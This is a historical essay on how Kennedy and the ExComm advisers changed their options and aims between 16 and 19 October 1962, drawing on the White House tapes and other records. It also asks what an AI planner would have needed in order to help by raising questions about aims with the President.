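# How Kennedy and his advisers revised options and aims in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and what an AI planner would have needed to take part

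## The crisis, the people who advised Kennedy, and the question about AI

The Cuban Missile Crisis was a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union in October 1962 over nuclear missiles that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had secretly shipped to Cuba. Its most dangerous stretch lasted thirteen days, from 16 October, when President John F. Kennedy learned of the missiles, to 28 October, when Khrushchev announced he would withdraw them. The Miller Center's *JFK and the Cuban Missile Crisis* dates the end of the tension to 20 November, the day Kennedy lifted his naval blockade of Cuba.

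Kennedy managed the crisis with a small group of advisers, which he later named the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm). Over thirteen days the group changed both its plans and its terms. At first they mostly discussed an air strike, but Kennedy chose a blockade, officially called a "quarantine" because a blockade is legally an act of war. The United States began by demanding that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, and ended by also giving a secret assurance that American missiles would be removed from Turkey. Because Kennedy taped many of the meetings, historians can follow some of these changes as they happened.

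### The missiles, the September warnings and Berlin

The discovery came from a single flight, according to the chronology in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Chang and Kornbluh, 1998). Early on 14 October Major Richard Heyser flew a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, over western Cuba. The next day photo analysts in Washington found the main components of a medium-range ballistic missile in his pictures of a field at San Cristóbal. On 17 October analysts identified the first site for a second type, the intermediate-range ballistic missile.

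*The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987) gives the CIA's figures from that week. The medium-range SS-4 could fly 1,020 nautical miles (about 1,900 kilometres), far enough to hit Savannah, New Orleans or the Panama Canal. The intermediate-range SS-5 could fly 2,200 nautical miles (about 4,100 kilometres), far enough to hit central and eastern Canada, southern Brazil and most of the United States. Soviet planners intended to install 24 SS-4 launchers and 16 SS-5 launchers, with two missiles for each. No SS-5 ever reached Cuba, though American officials could not be sure of that at the time.

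According to Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*, Kennedy and two of his closest advisers agreed that the missiles in Cuba did not realistically increase the military threat. The United States had about 177 intercontinental missiles and credited the Soviet Union with about 75, though the true Soviet figure was probably between 20 and 44. The three men wanted the missiles out of Cuba mostly for other reasons.

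Kennedy had created one reason himself. In the late summer Republican critics were accusing him of timidity over Cuba, and congressional elections were due in November. On 4 September he declared that if offensive missiles appeared on the island "the gravest issues would arise", and on 13 September he promised to do whatever American security required if Cuba became a Soviet offensive base. Soviet officials repeatedly assured him that this would not happen. On the first day of the crisis he expressed some regret about his warnings, saying, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." Because he had said the opposite, he thought that doing nothing would now increase the danger.

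The other reason was West Berlin, a city under Western protection deep inside Communist East Germany. Khrushchev had been pressing the Western powers over it since before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Zelikow and May (2001), in *Preface, The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy*, argue from the tapes that Berlin was Kennedy's main worry. He feared that if he let the missiles stay, Khrushchev would feel free to move on West Berlin, which no conventional force could defend. Kennedy would then have to abandon two and a half million people or use nuclear weapons. Historians have since found little evidence that Khrushchev had Berlin in mind when he sent the missiles, but the fear still shaped what Kennedy wanted to achieve and avoid.

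The United States had its own nuclear-armed Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, within range of the Soviet Union. Those in Turkey had become operational only that spring.

### The advisers and the thirteen days

On the morning of 16 October Kennedy dictated the names of about fourteen people he wanted to see. Others joined them as the days went on, and he made the group formal on 22 October. These ten advisers appear most often in the story:

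- Robert Kennedy, Attorney General and the President's brother.
- Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense.
- Dean Rusk, Secretary of State.
- McGeorge Bundy, National Security Adviser, who brought the President the news of the missiles.
- General Maxwell Taylor, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who favoured a large air strike.
- Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's leading specialist on the Soviet Union and a former ambassador in Moscow.
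- George Ball, Under Secretary of State.
- Adlai Stevenson, ambassador to the United Nations.
- John McCone, Director of the CIA, who had suspected since August that missiles were on their way.
- Theodore Sorensen, Special Counsel to the President and his speechwriter.

On the Soviet side the main contact in Washington was the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, whose own government had not told him about the missiles.

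The events below follow Chang and Kornbluh, and the last column follows a list of surviving tapes from the JFK Library.

| October 1962 | Events | Tape? |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 16 | Bundy informs Kennedy; the advisers meet twice at the White House. | Yes |
| Wed 17 | The advisers meet at the State Department without Kennedy; analysts identify the first SS-5 site. | No |
| Thu 18 | The Joint Chiefs recommend an air strike; the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, tells Kennedy that Soviet aid to Cuba is defensive. | Yes |
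| Fri 19 | Kennedy meets the Joint Chiefs and leaves on a campaign trip; working groups draft rival plans for a blockade and an air strike. | Yes |
| Sat 20 | Kennedy returns and directs the group to prepare the blockade. | No |
| Sun 21 | Kennedy gives the blockade final approval. | No |
| Mon 22 | Kennedy announces the missiles and the blockade on television. | Yes |
| Tue 23 | Kennedy signs the blockade proclamation; Robert Kennedy visits Dobrynin. | Yes |
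| Wed 24 | The blockade takes effect; most Soviet ships bound for Cuba stop or turn back. | Yes |
| Thu 25 | The Navy lets a Soviet tanker through; McCone reports that some missiles are operational. | Yes |
| Fri 26 | A private letter from Khrushchev proposes a settlement based on an American promise not to invade Cuba. | Yes |
| Sat 27 | A public letter from Khrushchev adds the Jupiters in Turkey; a Soviet crew shoots down a U-2 over Cuba; Robert Kennedy meets Dobrynin again. | Yes |
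| Sun 28 | Radio Moscow broadcasts Khrushchev's decision to dismantle the missiles and ship them home. | No |

### Fixed aims and revised aims

We can describe a group like this as choosing the means to a fixed aim, or as revising its aim and its options together, each in the light of the other. Buying a house shows the difference. Suppose a couple want three bedrooms, half an hour from work, at a price they can afford. As long as they keep to those requirements, they only have to search, which takes accurate information about the houses for sale and some patience, and a decent estate agent can do most of it for them. Then the agent shows them, by mistake, a two-bedroom house beside a wood, and they find that they care more about the wood than about the third bedroom. Their requirements change, and so does the list of houses worth visiting, which now includes some an hour from work.

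It may be hard to tell afterwards whether visiting the house changed what the couple wanted or only uncovered it. The difference matters to anyone trying to help, because better questions at the start might have brought out a wish for quiet that the couple already had, but could not have brought out one they formed only when they saw the house.

Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, gave good evidence for the view that Kennedy's aim stayed fixed during the missile crisis. He saw Kennedy on the morning of 16 October and recalled that neither of them doubted that the bases had to go, and that "the only question was how it was to be done." Kennedy never gave up on removal. But Bohlen left for France the next day, and he was speaking in 1964, after the outcome was known. Kennedy also wanted to avoid a war over Berlin and to hold the Western alliance together. An air strike might have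 destroyed the missiles but started that war. Over the thirteen days, Kennedy changed his mind about what he would give up for removal, and how much, and so about what sort of ending he could accept.

Almost any sequence of decisions can be explained afterward as the pursuit of fixed aims. Even this could be explained by saying that Kennedy had a settled ranking of outcomes from the start and only learned more about which ones he could get. Better evidence that the aims changed would be a remark, made before anyone knew the result, in which someone considers an option and then restates what the group is trying to achieve. Such remarks may or may not survive in the records.

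### What survives on tape and paper

The tapes come closest. Robert Bouck of the Secret Service installed the recording system on the weekend of 28 and 29 July 1962, according to Naftali, Zelikow and May (2001) in *Prologue*, although the JFK Library's *White House Tape Recordings* dates the installation to that spring. Bouck hid microphones in the Cabinet Room and the Oval Office, and Kennedy turned them on with concealed switches. Hardly anyone else knew about the system, though Robert Kennedy may have. Sorensen was astonished when he found out years later. More than 20 hours of ExComm meetings survive. They preserve interruptions, half-formed ideas and changes of mind, which participants rarely write down and soon forget.

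The recordings have gaps. To keep the discovery secret, Kennedy kept his public engagements. On 17 October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, he met the West German foreign minister, attended a church service and flew to Connecticut to campaign. His advisers spent much of that day and the next few in conference rooms at the State Department, where he had no microphones. The University of Virginia Press' *The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy* describes every ExComm meeting as at least partly on tape, but the library's list has no tape for 28 October. Some passages are unintelligible, and every transcript involves guesswork. Zelikow and May spent many hours listening to each hour of tape before publishing their first transcripts in 1997, and they corrected them four years later.

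Kennedy knew about the microphones, but Zelikow and May think he did not perform for them. They argue that he said things that would have damaged him badly in public, had no reason to expect that anyone would hear the tapes without his consent, and could not have known which opinions would look wise later. This is a persuasive argument that he was not speaking for posterity. He could still have left the machine off when it suited him, and the editors accept that he sometimes did. A listener also cannot be sure from a tape whether a speaker means what he says or is trying out an argument on the others in the room.

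Minutes and memoranda fill some of the gaps. The CIA has published several of McCone's papers for 17 October, including records of an 8:30 meeting in Ball's conference room and a short talk with the President an hour later. The Joint Chiefs held their own meetings at the Pentagon, for which the Office of the Historian's *October 1962* lists notes taken from transcripts. Papers like these are reliable on who attended and what they decided. They are much less reliable on how people reached those decisions, and the writer is often a participant with a case to make.

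Planning papers show what officials were prepared to consider. On 18 October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, was already making handwritten notes on a possible final agreement. The notes, which the National Security Archive (2012) published fifty years later, are good evidence that the idea existed in the Pentagon on that date, but they don't show that the President had heard of it. Cables are useful because they carry times, which we need in order to judge what the advisers should have known. Khrushchev's private letter of 26 October, for instance, reached the State Department in four parts, the last some twelve hours after the American embassy in Moscow had received the text.

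Researchers waited a long time for access to documents on the crisis. Chang and Kornbluh (1998) report that researchers found some important files in a shopping cart in the State Department's basement, and that about three thousand records were kept in one room on its seventh floor until a lawsuit forced the release of most of them in the late 1980s. Nearly all of the available documents give the view from Washington.

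### The memoir and the tapes

Until then, accounts of the crisis relied mainly on memoirs, the most famous of which was *Thirteen Days* by Robert Kennedy (1969). He drafted it in 1967, using whatever transcripts existed and almost certainly the tapes themselves. Most of the passages he credited to "diaries" seem to come from the secret recordings. The book therefore drew on the best available source, but readers could not yet check it. Morgan (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, adds that Robert Kennedy wrote it to help a presidential run and that, after he was assassinated in 1968, Sorensen edited it heavily.

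The memoir described a firm and careful President who let his advisers argue freely and then made the Soviet Union back down. Robert Kennedy credited the success to that freedom to debate. He wrote that he had told Dobrynin on 27 October that the Jupiters could not be part of an exchange but would probably be gone before long. Sorensen and another Kennedy aide, Arthur Schlesinger, had already published similar accounts. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), for years the leading academic study, relied on these books, and this view of the crisis lasted into the 1980s.

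The tapes changed this account slowly, as archivists released them over about two decades. Bundy's transcript of the meetings of 27 October, which appeared in 1987, shows the President arguing for hours that the United States should take Khrushchev's public offer on Turkey, while most of his advisers resisted. Bernstein harshly criticizes the discussions in general as often aimless, with little attention to why Khrushchev had acted. The recordings alone could not reveal the secret assurance, because a smaller group agreed on it after the main meeting and Robert Kennedy delivered it at the Justice Department. It came out through the later testimony of Bundy, Rusk and Dobrynin. Dobrynin also denied that Robert Kennedy had threatened military action that evening, and no tape exists to settle the point.

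### The question about a machine

No computer in 1962 could have joined the discussion in the Cabinet Room. Today an official could give the same photographs, estimates and cables to an AI planner, meaning an AI system that proposes, compares or revises courses of action for political and military leaders. Such a system would mainly have needed to forecast the effects of each option if Kennedy's group was only looking for the best means to a fixed aim. But if the group was also working out what it wanted, forecasts would not have been enough, because someone also had to notice that an option had put an aim in doubt and raise it with Kennedy, the only person with the authority to change it. What would an AI planner have needed to contribute to that process?

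## The tapes of 16 to 18 October: one option becomes several

On Monday 15 October, while analysts were still working on Heyser's photographs, McNamara met the Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) to review their standing plans for an attack on Cuba. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 15*, he told them that the President wanted no military action within the next three months but could not be sure of this because he did not control events.

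By lunchtime on Tuesday Kennedy had said that the United States would certainly destroy the missiles. He and most of his advisers had come to prefer a blockade by midnight on Thursday, though it would leave the missiles in place for at least a while. In between, they learned new facts, invented some options and dropped others, and occasionally said something new about their aims. The tapes usually show which of these was happening.

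### Tuesday morning: Kennedy's three options

The first meeting began at 11:50 with the photographs. Sidney Graybeal, a missile specialist, told Kennedy that analysts had looked hard for nuclear warheads and found none, according to the transcript in the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings, October 16, 1962*. McNamara pointed out that the sites had no fence, and he could not believe that the Soviets would leave warheads in an open field. The missiles were therefore probably not ready to fire, but nobody could say how long that would last. Graybeal thought the crews could prepare one missile in two or three hours if they had already checked everything.

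Rusk said that the United States had to eliminate the base, either by a sudden air strike or by building up the crisis in public until someone on the other side gave way. The second course would involve the allies, the Organization of American States (OAS, the regional body of the Americas) and a private message to the Cuban leader, Fidel Castro. Taylor wanted a complete surprise strike, with a naval blockade to keep out replacements. The group therefore heard of a blockade within the first hour, but only as an addition to the bombing.

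McNamara asked everyone to accept two conditions. Any strike had to come before the missiles could fire, and it had to hit the airfields, the aircraft and any nuclear stores as well as the missiles. He expected perhaps two or three thousand Cuban casualties. Bundy asked whether the strike had to be so wide, and saw a political advantage in a "surgical" attack on the missiles alone. McNamara answered that Castro's fighters could fly in low over the sea and bomb the American coast in revenge.

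The John F. Kennedy Library's *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962* then shows Kennedy trying to sort out what he had heard. He first listed a strike on the three missile bases, a broader strike that took in airfields and anti-aircraft missiles, and a combination of both with a blockade. Robert Kennedy reminded him of invasion and warned that the broader strike would kill "an awful lot of people" and that the Soviets would feel almost obliged to send more missiles. By the end of the meeting the President had reduced the list to a strike on the missiles, a general air strike and an invasion. He left the two larger attacks open but said of the missile strike, "We're certainly going to do number one."

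Bundy immediately asked whether Kennedy had definitely decided against a political approach, and someone, probably Taylor, replied that they would develop both. Even so, every option on Kennedy's own list was an attack of some size. The discovery of the missiles had given him both an aim, removing them from Cuba, and an option, bombing them. When he talked of "taking out" the missiles, he meant both and did not yet separate them. After lunch he told Stevenson that the alternatives were to wipe the missiles out from the air or "to take other steps to render the weapons inoperable," so he may have been a little less committed to bombing than he sounded.

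### The deadline

McNamara's condition about timing determined how quickly the group had to work for the rest of the week. He argued that if the missiles became operational before the strike, the Air Force could not promise to destroy them all before someone launched one, and a launch would cause chaos on part of the East Coast. Rusk was not convinced, because he thought firing a missile from Cuba would start a general nuclear war, a much bigger decision for the Soviet government than whether to save a few launchers. McNamara replied that nobody in the room knew how Moscow communicated with the sites or who controlled the warheads. He said he would advise against any air attack if he saw a warhead beside a working launcher.

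That afternoon McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs whether they would attack even after the missiles could fire. They said yes, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 16*. They presumed that the Soviets would not start a nuclear war with the United States. McNamara and the Chiefs were discussing the same air strike, and both wanted to avoid a nuclear explosion on American soil. But they disagreed about whether a Soviet officer in Cuba might fire without orders, which neither could check. Because McNamara feared that one might, he wanted any strike to come before the missiles could fire.

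Kennedy planned around the earliest date the bombers could fly, Saturday 20 October. Pilots would photograph the island on Wednesday, analysts would interpret the film on Thursday, and planners would prepare target folders on Friday. Estimates of when the missiles would be ready were much vaguer. An intelligence officer told the Chiefs on Tuesday morning that an all-out effort could make them ready in 24 hours. That evening General Marshall Carter, McCone's deputy at the CIA, gave about two weeks for the whole complex but conceded that one missile might be ready much sooner. By Thursday a committee of specialists expected between 16 and 32 missiles to be operational in a week or slightly more. Taylor nevertheless kept asking for more time to find targets and rehearse pilots, and on Thursday he named the following Tuesday as the best day to attack.

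The same condition made it hard to talk to the Soviets first. Kennedy saw on Tuesday morning that if he announced a strike four days ahead, the Soviets might announce within three that they had warheads on the missiles and would fire if attacked. McNamara also thought the secret would hold for only about a week before the news spread through Congress. Anyone who favoured diplomacy therefore had to explain why it was worth losing the chance to strike.

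### Tuesday evening: what sort of problem was it?

When the group met again at 6:30, McNamara brought a broader set of choices. He and Gilpatric had outlined them in the forty minutes before they left the Pentagon, according to Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*.

His political course meant approaching Castro, Khrushchev and the allies openly. He doubted it would work and thought it would almost rule out an attack later. His military course ranged from a strike on the missiles to an invasion by between 90,000 and more than 150,000 troops. The Chiefs' preferred version needed roughly 700 to 1,000 sorties (flights by a single aircraft) a day for five days. He was almost certain that any attack would bring a Soviet military response somewhere in the world.

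Between the two he described a course the group had not yet discussed. The United States would announce that it would watch Cuba from the air indefinitely, stop any more offensive weapons from entering, and threaten to attack the Soviet Union if Cuba made an offensive move. Bundy asked, "Attack who?" This course was the first version of the blockade as an alternative to bombing, and it included no plan for removing the missiles already in Cuba.

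Bundy then asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. McNamara had put the question to the Chiefs that afternoon and they had answered "substantially", but his own view was "not at all". Taylor agreed that these were only a few more missiles aimed at the United States, but added that they could become an important reinforcement to the Soviet force and that missiles in Cuba would matter far more to Americans than missiles in the Soviet Union. Carter said that the intelligence estimators had also seen no improvement in the Soviet position. He was wrong, but nobody in the room corrected him. Naftali and Zelikow point out that the experts in every agency had written that missiles in Cuba would materially improve the Soviet position.

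Kennedy mostly sided with McNamara. He said the Soviets could already blow up the United States and asked what difference the missiles made. But he also imagined the Soviets building up their bases in Cuba and then putting pressure on Berlin, and he had publicly promised not to allow such a buildup. "After all," he said, "this is a political struggle as much as military." Robert Kennedy worried that Castro might use the missiles to keep American troops out of Venezuela. Edwin Martin, who handled Latin America at the State Department, thought it mattered more that the country had "sat back and let them do it to us."

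They all still thought the missiles had to go, as they had that morning, but their reasons had changed, and this affected the choice of means. If the danger was a Soviet first strike, the best plan was to destroy the most weapons, but if it was a loss of trust in American promises, a plan that horrified the allies might do as much harm as the missiles.

McNamara was also unhappy with how the discussion was going. When Kennedy asked what the Pentagon needed to do in the next 24 hours to be ready, McNamara said that planning a small strike was easy, but that nobody had properly considered what would follow any of these actions. He did not know "what kind of a world we live in after we have struck Cuba", including whether an uprising would force an invasion or where Khrushchev would respond. He wanted the State and Defense Departments to write down each plan and its likely consequences that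 night, and to include both views if they disagreed.

Robert Kennedy gave him the example of the Americans destroying the sites and the Soviets building more in six months. McNamara said they would have to impose a blockade after any limited strike. Robert Kennedy answered that they would then have to sink Russian ships and submarines. If it was going to come to that, he said, perhaps they should get into the war now and take their losses. A little later he wondered aloud about finding a pretext at Guantánamo, the American naval base in Cuba, or in some incident with a ship.

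The President spent much of the evening defending the smallest attack. Taylor told him that the Chiefs would rather do nothing than hit only the missiles. "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one," Kennedy replied. He argued that a strike on the missiles would be easier to explain, and that a wider attack would raise the chance of a wider war. If they bombed all the airfields, he said, they would not have much of an argument left against invading.

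Kennedy then left the room with the recorder still running, and McNamara explained to the others where his blockade idea had come from. He did not think the missiles posed a military problem, so he had asked himself what problem they did pose and gone back to Kennedy's September warning. Kennedy had promised to act if Cuba acquired an offensive capability, but he had not said that he would attack. McNamara reasoned that acting could mean preventing the weapons from being used. That would require constant surveillance, a search of every ship, and an ultimatum to Khrushchev threatening a full nuclear strike at any sign of a launch from Cuba. He called this a "little package" to meet the requirement for action, and said the problem was mainly a domestic political one.

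McNamara's colleagues raised many objections to the blockade. Bundy asked what would happen if a ship refused to stop, since the Navy would have to shoot. Martin worried about gaps in the surveillance at night, and Ball suspected that running a blockade might involve the country more deeply than a strike would. Carter said that to the American people, action meant military action. McNamara himself denied that he was arguing for a blockade, but he drew laughter when he added, "But wait until you work on the others."

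McNamara had replaced the aim of removing the missiles with the weaker one of making sure that nobody fired them, and then built this proposal to fit. He did so without any new facts. This is the clearest case on the Tuesday tapes of someone restating an aim to find a new course of action. But he was only an adviser, and Kennedy heard the option that evening without the reasoning behind it.

### Wednesday: why the air strike kept growing

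Overnight the Pentagon's Joint Staff worked out how many sorties it would need for five sets of targets, each wider than the last. The figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 17*:

| Category | Targets | Sorties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Missile sites and nuclear storage | 52 |
| II | The same, plus Il-28 bombers and MiG-21 fighters | 104 |
| III | The same, plus other aircraft, anti-aircraft missiles, coastal missiles and missile boats | 194 |
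| IV | All significant military targets except tanks | 474 |
| V | All military targets, as a prelude to invasion | 2,002 |

The first figure helped the case for a small strike. On Tuesday evening McNamara had told Kennedy that even the most limited attack would probably take several hundred sorties, though he later spoke of 50 to 100.

But each category of target gave planners a reason to add the next. If the bombers hit only the missiles, Castro's aircraft could retaliate against Florida, so they would have to hit the aircraft too. To reach the airfields safely, they would have to destroy the anti-aircraft missiles. McCone added on Thursday that they would need to destroy those anyway, because reconnaissance planes would have to keep flying over the island to see what was left.

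The staff's method of calculation also raised the figures. *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow, 2001) explains that planners counted the points to hit within each target, used training results to judge how many bombs each point needed, and allowed for aircraft lost to enemy fire or breakdown. At first the totals rose because analysts kept finding targets. Several days later they rose again because the staff added fighter escorts, attacks on air defences and flights to photograph the damage, which earlier totals had not explicitly included. "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen," Taylor told his colleagues, exasperated because the White House had already seen the lower figures.

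The Chiefs had another motive for opposing the small strike. They decided to put their opposition on record because they might otherwise be blamed if things went wrong. This account comes from notes that someone made by hand in 1976 from transcripts the Pentagon has apparently since destroyed, so we cannot tell how openly the Chiefs said this or who said it.

New facts explain only part of the growth. The rest came from an aim that the planners had added. Kennedy wanted to remove some missiles, while Taylor had said on Tuesday that he wanted to eliminate, as far as possible, "every weapon that can strike the United States." Taylor's aim was understandable for a soldier responsible for Florida's safety, but as the staff planned more thoroughly to meet it, they became less able to offer Kennedy the limited attack he had asked for.

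At that day's untaped meetings in the State Department, about fifteen officials discussed the case for and against a blockade in detail for the first time. McNamara and Gilpatric again played down the missiles' effect on the balance of power, and McCone and Taylor again disagreed. The group still concluded that the missiles could not stay. By midnight it had five courses to choose from, ranging from a political warning and a blockade to immediate invasion. Accounts of who favoured which course do not always match. Sorensen told Kennedy the next morning that Rusk favoured a strike without warning, but in the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 18* Taylor reports that Rusk had rejected a strike on the missile sites alone.

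### Thursday: the new sites and Thompson's blockade

Kennedy rejoined his advisers at 11:10 on Thursday morning. Arthur Lundahl, who ran the photographic interpretation centre, showed them two building sites near Guanajay, southwest of Havana, with concrete launch pads and control bunkers. The layout suggested intermediate-range missiles, with about twice the range of those already found. He cautioned that analysts had never firmly identified such a site, even in the Soviet Union. He also showed them 22 crates, probably holding Il-28 bombers, at an airfield in the far west of Cuba.

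The new sites were the most important discovery of the three days, and they changed several minds before the meeting started. Taylor had told the Chiefs at half past nine that air strikes were no longer enough and that "occupation is the only answer". In the Cabinet Room he explained why: "you can't destroy a hole in the ground." Bombers could not stop the Soviets from digging. The new sites made it harder to believe that a quick raid would settle anything, but they did not make matters more urgent, because the Soviets usually took about six months to finish one.

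McNamara advised Kennedy to drop categories I and II and to consider no military option short of a full invasion. Kennedy asked him why the new information had changed his recommendation. McNamara replied that it hadn't, really, because he had already thought the night before that there were more targets than they knew of, and the photographs had confirmed this.

McNamara then repeated that the missiles did not alter the military position at all, though he acknowledged that the Chiefs and many in his own department disagreed. He saw the problem as holding the alliance together, preparing Khrushchev for America's future moves and satisfying the public at home. Kennedy immediately used this as an argument against the strike. He said that most of the allies thought Americans "slightly demented" about Cuba, and that many people would see an attack as a mad act caused by a loss of nerve. If the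 missiles made so little difference, Europeans were unlikely to think that they justified a war.

When Bundy asked Thompson what he would do, Thompson said he preferred a blockade, with a declaration of war on Cuba to make it lawful. An air strike would kill a lot of Russians, and he thought Khrushchev would then have to respond, very probably by destroying an American base in Turkey. He doubted the Soviets would resist a blockade limited to offensive weapons. They had done outrageous things, he said, but had "a curious faculty of wanting a legal basis". He also wanted every step to make it as easy as possible for Khrushchev to back down.

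Kennedy asked, "What do we do with the weapons already there?" The blockade McNamara proposed on Tuesday included no way to remove them, so Thompson proposed a blockade with a demand that the Soviets dismantle the missiles. The United States would watch the missiles constantly and attack if they were armed. Thompson warned that this might lead to the same fighting, but he thought the United States would have a better case before the world and less risk of a big war. He had turned an option designed for living with the missiles into a way of removing them. This changed the option without changing Kennedy's aim, which is probably one reason it appealed to people who had found McNamara's version too weak.

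The blockade still drew strong objections. Robert Kennedy called it "a very slow death", months of stopping ships while people yelled and screamed. Alexis Johnson, a senior State Department official, expected Khrushchev to blockade Berlin in return and trade one blockade for the other. McCone thought Khrushchev would send ships straight through, and feared that talks would trap the United States while work on the missile sites continued. The President pointed out that the Soviets could keep building with what they already had in Cuba. He also disliked the declaration of war, because he saw no sense in declaring war without invading.

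During this argument Kennedy set out what a good option would have to achieve. He said they had to act, or the alliance would disintegrate, and the question was which action "lessens the chances of a nuclear exchange, which obviously is the final failure", while keeping some solidarity with the allies. On Tuesday morning he had gone straight from the photographs to a strike. His remarks now show him giving more weight to avoiding nuclear war once he had seen where the options might lead. They don't prove that this was a new aim, since he had surely feared nuclear war on Tuesday as well.

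### The Pearl Harbor objection

On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii without warning, and Americans had since regarded it as the model of a treacherous act. Carter was the first on these tapes to compare a surprise strike on Cuba to Pearl Harbor. On Tuesday evening, after the President had left, he said that such an attack frightened him because of what might follow it.

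Ball raised a different objection in a memorandum on Wednesday. He wrote that the United States had tried Japanese leaders as war criminals because of Pearl Harbor, and that a surprise attack would go against everything the country had stood for. He repeated the point to Kennedy on Thursday, saying that one might expect such conduct from the Soviet Union but not from the United States. He said the United States had to give Khrushchev 24 hours' warning, even if the chance of a peaceful answer was an illusion.

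Kennedy responded by adjusting the strike. He could announce the missiles on Friday afternoon and destroy them on Saturday, and then "it isn't Pearl Harbor in that sense." When Taylor said that the forces would not be ready until Sunday, Kennedy remarked that Sunday had "historic disadvantages", since Japan had attacked Pearl Harbor on a Sunday. But announcing the missiles first gave up surprise, the plan's whole military advantage. Dillon, the Treasury Secretary, thought a warning would be useful only for the historical record, since nothing Khrushchev said would stop the attack.

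Robert Kennedy then told his brother, "I think George Ball has a hell of a good point." He said the question was "what kind of a country we are." For fifteen years, he argued, Americans had said that the Russians might strike first but that the United States never would, and now they were going to strike a small country first to save time. Rusk talked of carrying the mark of Cain for the rest of their lives.

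Ball and Robert Kennedy were both partly talking about consequences, since a country that shocks its allies may lose them. But Robert Kennedy's question about what kind of country America was would have applied even if no ally had complained. Nobody had listed that concern among the aims on Tuesday. It came up only when the group looked closely at the option of a surprise attack and disliked what they saw. Of the changes on these tapes, this is the best candidate for an aim the group discovered by considering an option.

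We should not make too much of one speech, though, because on Tuesday the same man had been looking for a pretext for war. According to the Office of the Historian's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19*, on Friday he at first favoured attacking without telling anyone beforehand and joined the team that prepared the case for a strike, though he also warned that people would accuse them of another Pearl Harbor. Thompson, who wanted to avoid a strike as much as anyone, thought the prospect of killing Russians was by far the strongest argument against it.

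### Thursday night: a blockade first

Towards the end of the morning, McNamara said only two courses were left, a rapid introduction to military action and a slow one. The rapid course was to give Khrushchev brief notice and then strike, and the slow course was to make a political statement and impose a blockade. After President Kennedy left, Bundy asked whether anyone supported a blockade without a strike. Thompson, McNamara and Robert Kennedy all said they did.

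Robert Kennedy still pressed McNamara hard on whether they would let the Soviets go on building the missiles. McNamara admitted that they would. He would insist on removing the danger, but not on stopping the work the next day. Two days earlier he had insisted on acting before the missiles were ready. The two positions were consistent because his deadline had always applied to an air strike, which might provoke someone into firing. Without a strike, the group had time to bargain. He had changed his position mainly because a strike would kill several hundred Soviet citizens, and Khrushchev would then have to respond strongly.

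That evening Kennedy brought his advisers to the private floor of the White House, where he had no microphones and reporters would not notice them. Near midnight he went down to the Oval Office, switched on the recorder and dictated what had happened. Opinion had moved during the day from a first strike to a blockade, which would begin on Sunday night. The Navy would at first stop only further offensive weapons, and could tighten the blockade later. Kennedy was anxious not to announce a state of war and wanted "a limited blockade for a limited purpose." Bundy, who had argued for the surgical strike on Tuesday, now opposed any action because he expected the Soviets to retaliate in Berlin.

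This is one man's summary of an untaped meeting, but Taylor gave the Joint Chiefs much the same account the next morning. The table lists the options discussed and the aims stated on each day. The Wednesday entries come from papers and later summaries.

| Day | Options under discussion | Stated aims |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 16 October | Strike on the missiles only; wider air strike; invasion; political approach to Castro, Khrushchev and the allies; blockade with surveillance, leaving the missiles in place | Eliminate the base; strike before the missiles can fire; keep the September promise; protect Berlin; for McNamara, prevent the missiles' use |
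| Wednesday 17 October | Ultimatum, then a strike; limited strike with notice only to key allies; political warning, then a blockade; large strike after some political preparation; invasion | Not let the missiles stay; for Bohlen and Thompson, not let Cuba distract from Berlin; for Ball, not betray American traditions |
| Thursday 18 October | Wider air strike, with or without warning; invasion; blockade with a demand for removal, with or without a declaration of war; for Bundy, no action | Reduce the chance of a nuclear exchange; hold the alliance together; remove the missiles; leave Khrushchev a way to back down; for Robert Kennedy, not be a country that strikes first |

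## Planning papers and minutes, 19 to 25 October: choosing and running the blockade

By Friday 19 October Kennedy was leaning towards a blockade, which the Joint Chiefs thought was a mistake. Taylor briefed the Chiefs at nine that morning. They agreed to recommend a massive air strike without warning but disagreed about an invasion, which Taylor still resisted. At 9:45 they joined Kennedy and McNamara in the Cabinet Room. Kennedy recorded the meeting but taped nothing more until Monday, so historians have to rely on minutes and planning papers for the weekend when he made his decision.

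### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

In the transcript edited by Naftali and Zelikow, Kennedy began with Berlin. He said that attacking Cuba would clear the way for the Soviets to take the city, just as the British and French attack on Egypt in 1956 had helped them to crush Hungary. The allies cared about Berlin, not Cuba, and would blame "the trigger-happy Americans who lost Berlin". If the Soviets took Berlin, his only remaining response would be to fire nuclear weapons. He thought a blockade was not much better, because the Soviets could blockade Berlin in return and say that the Americans had started it. He said the answer would have been quite easy if Cuba had been the only problem.

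General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, disagreed. He thought the Soviets would push hard on Berlin if the United States did *not* attack, because the Americans would already be retreating. If the United States did attack, and Kennedy told the Soviets he would still fight for Berlin, LeMay expected them not to retaliate. A blockade, he argued, would give them time to hide the missiles in the woods and let the United States drift into war on worse terms. "This is almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich," he said, meaning the 1938 agreement that let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia. Kennedy did not answer the remark, which was also personal because his father had supported appeasement while ambassador in London at the time.

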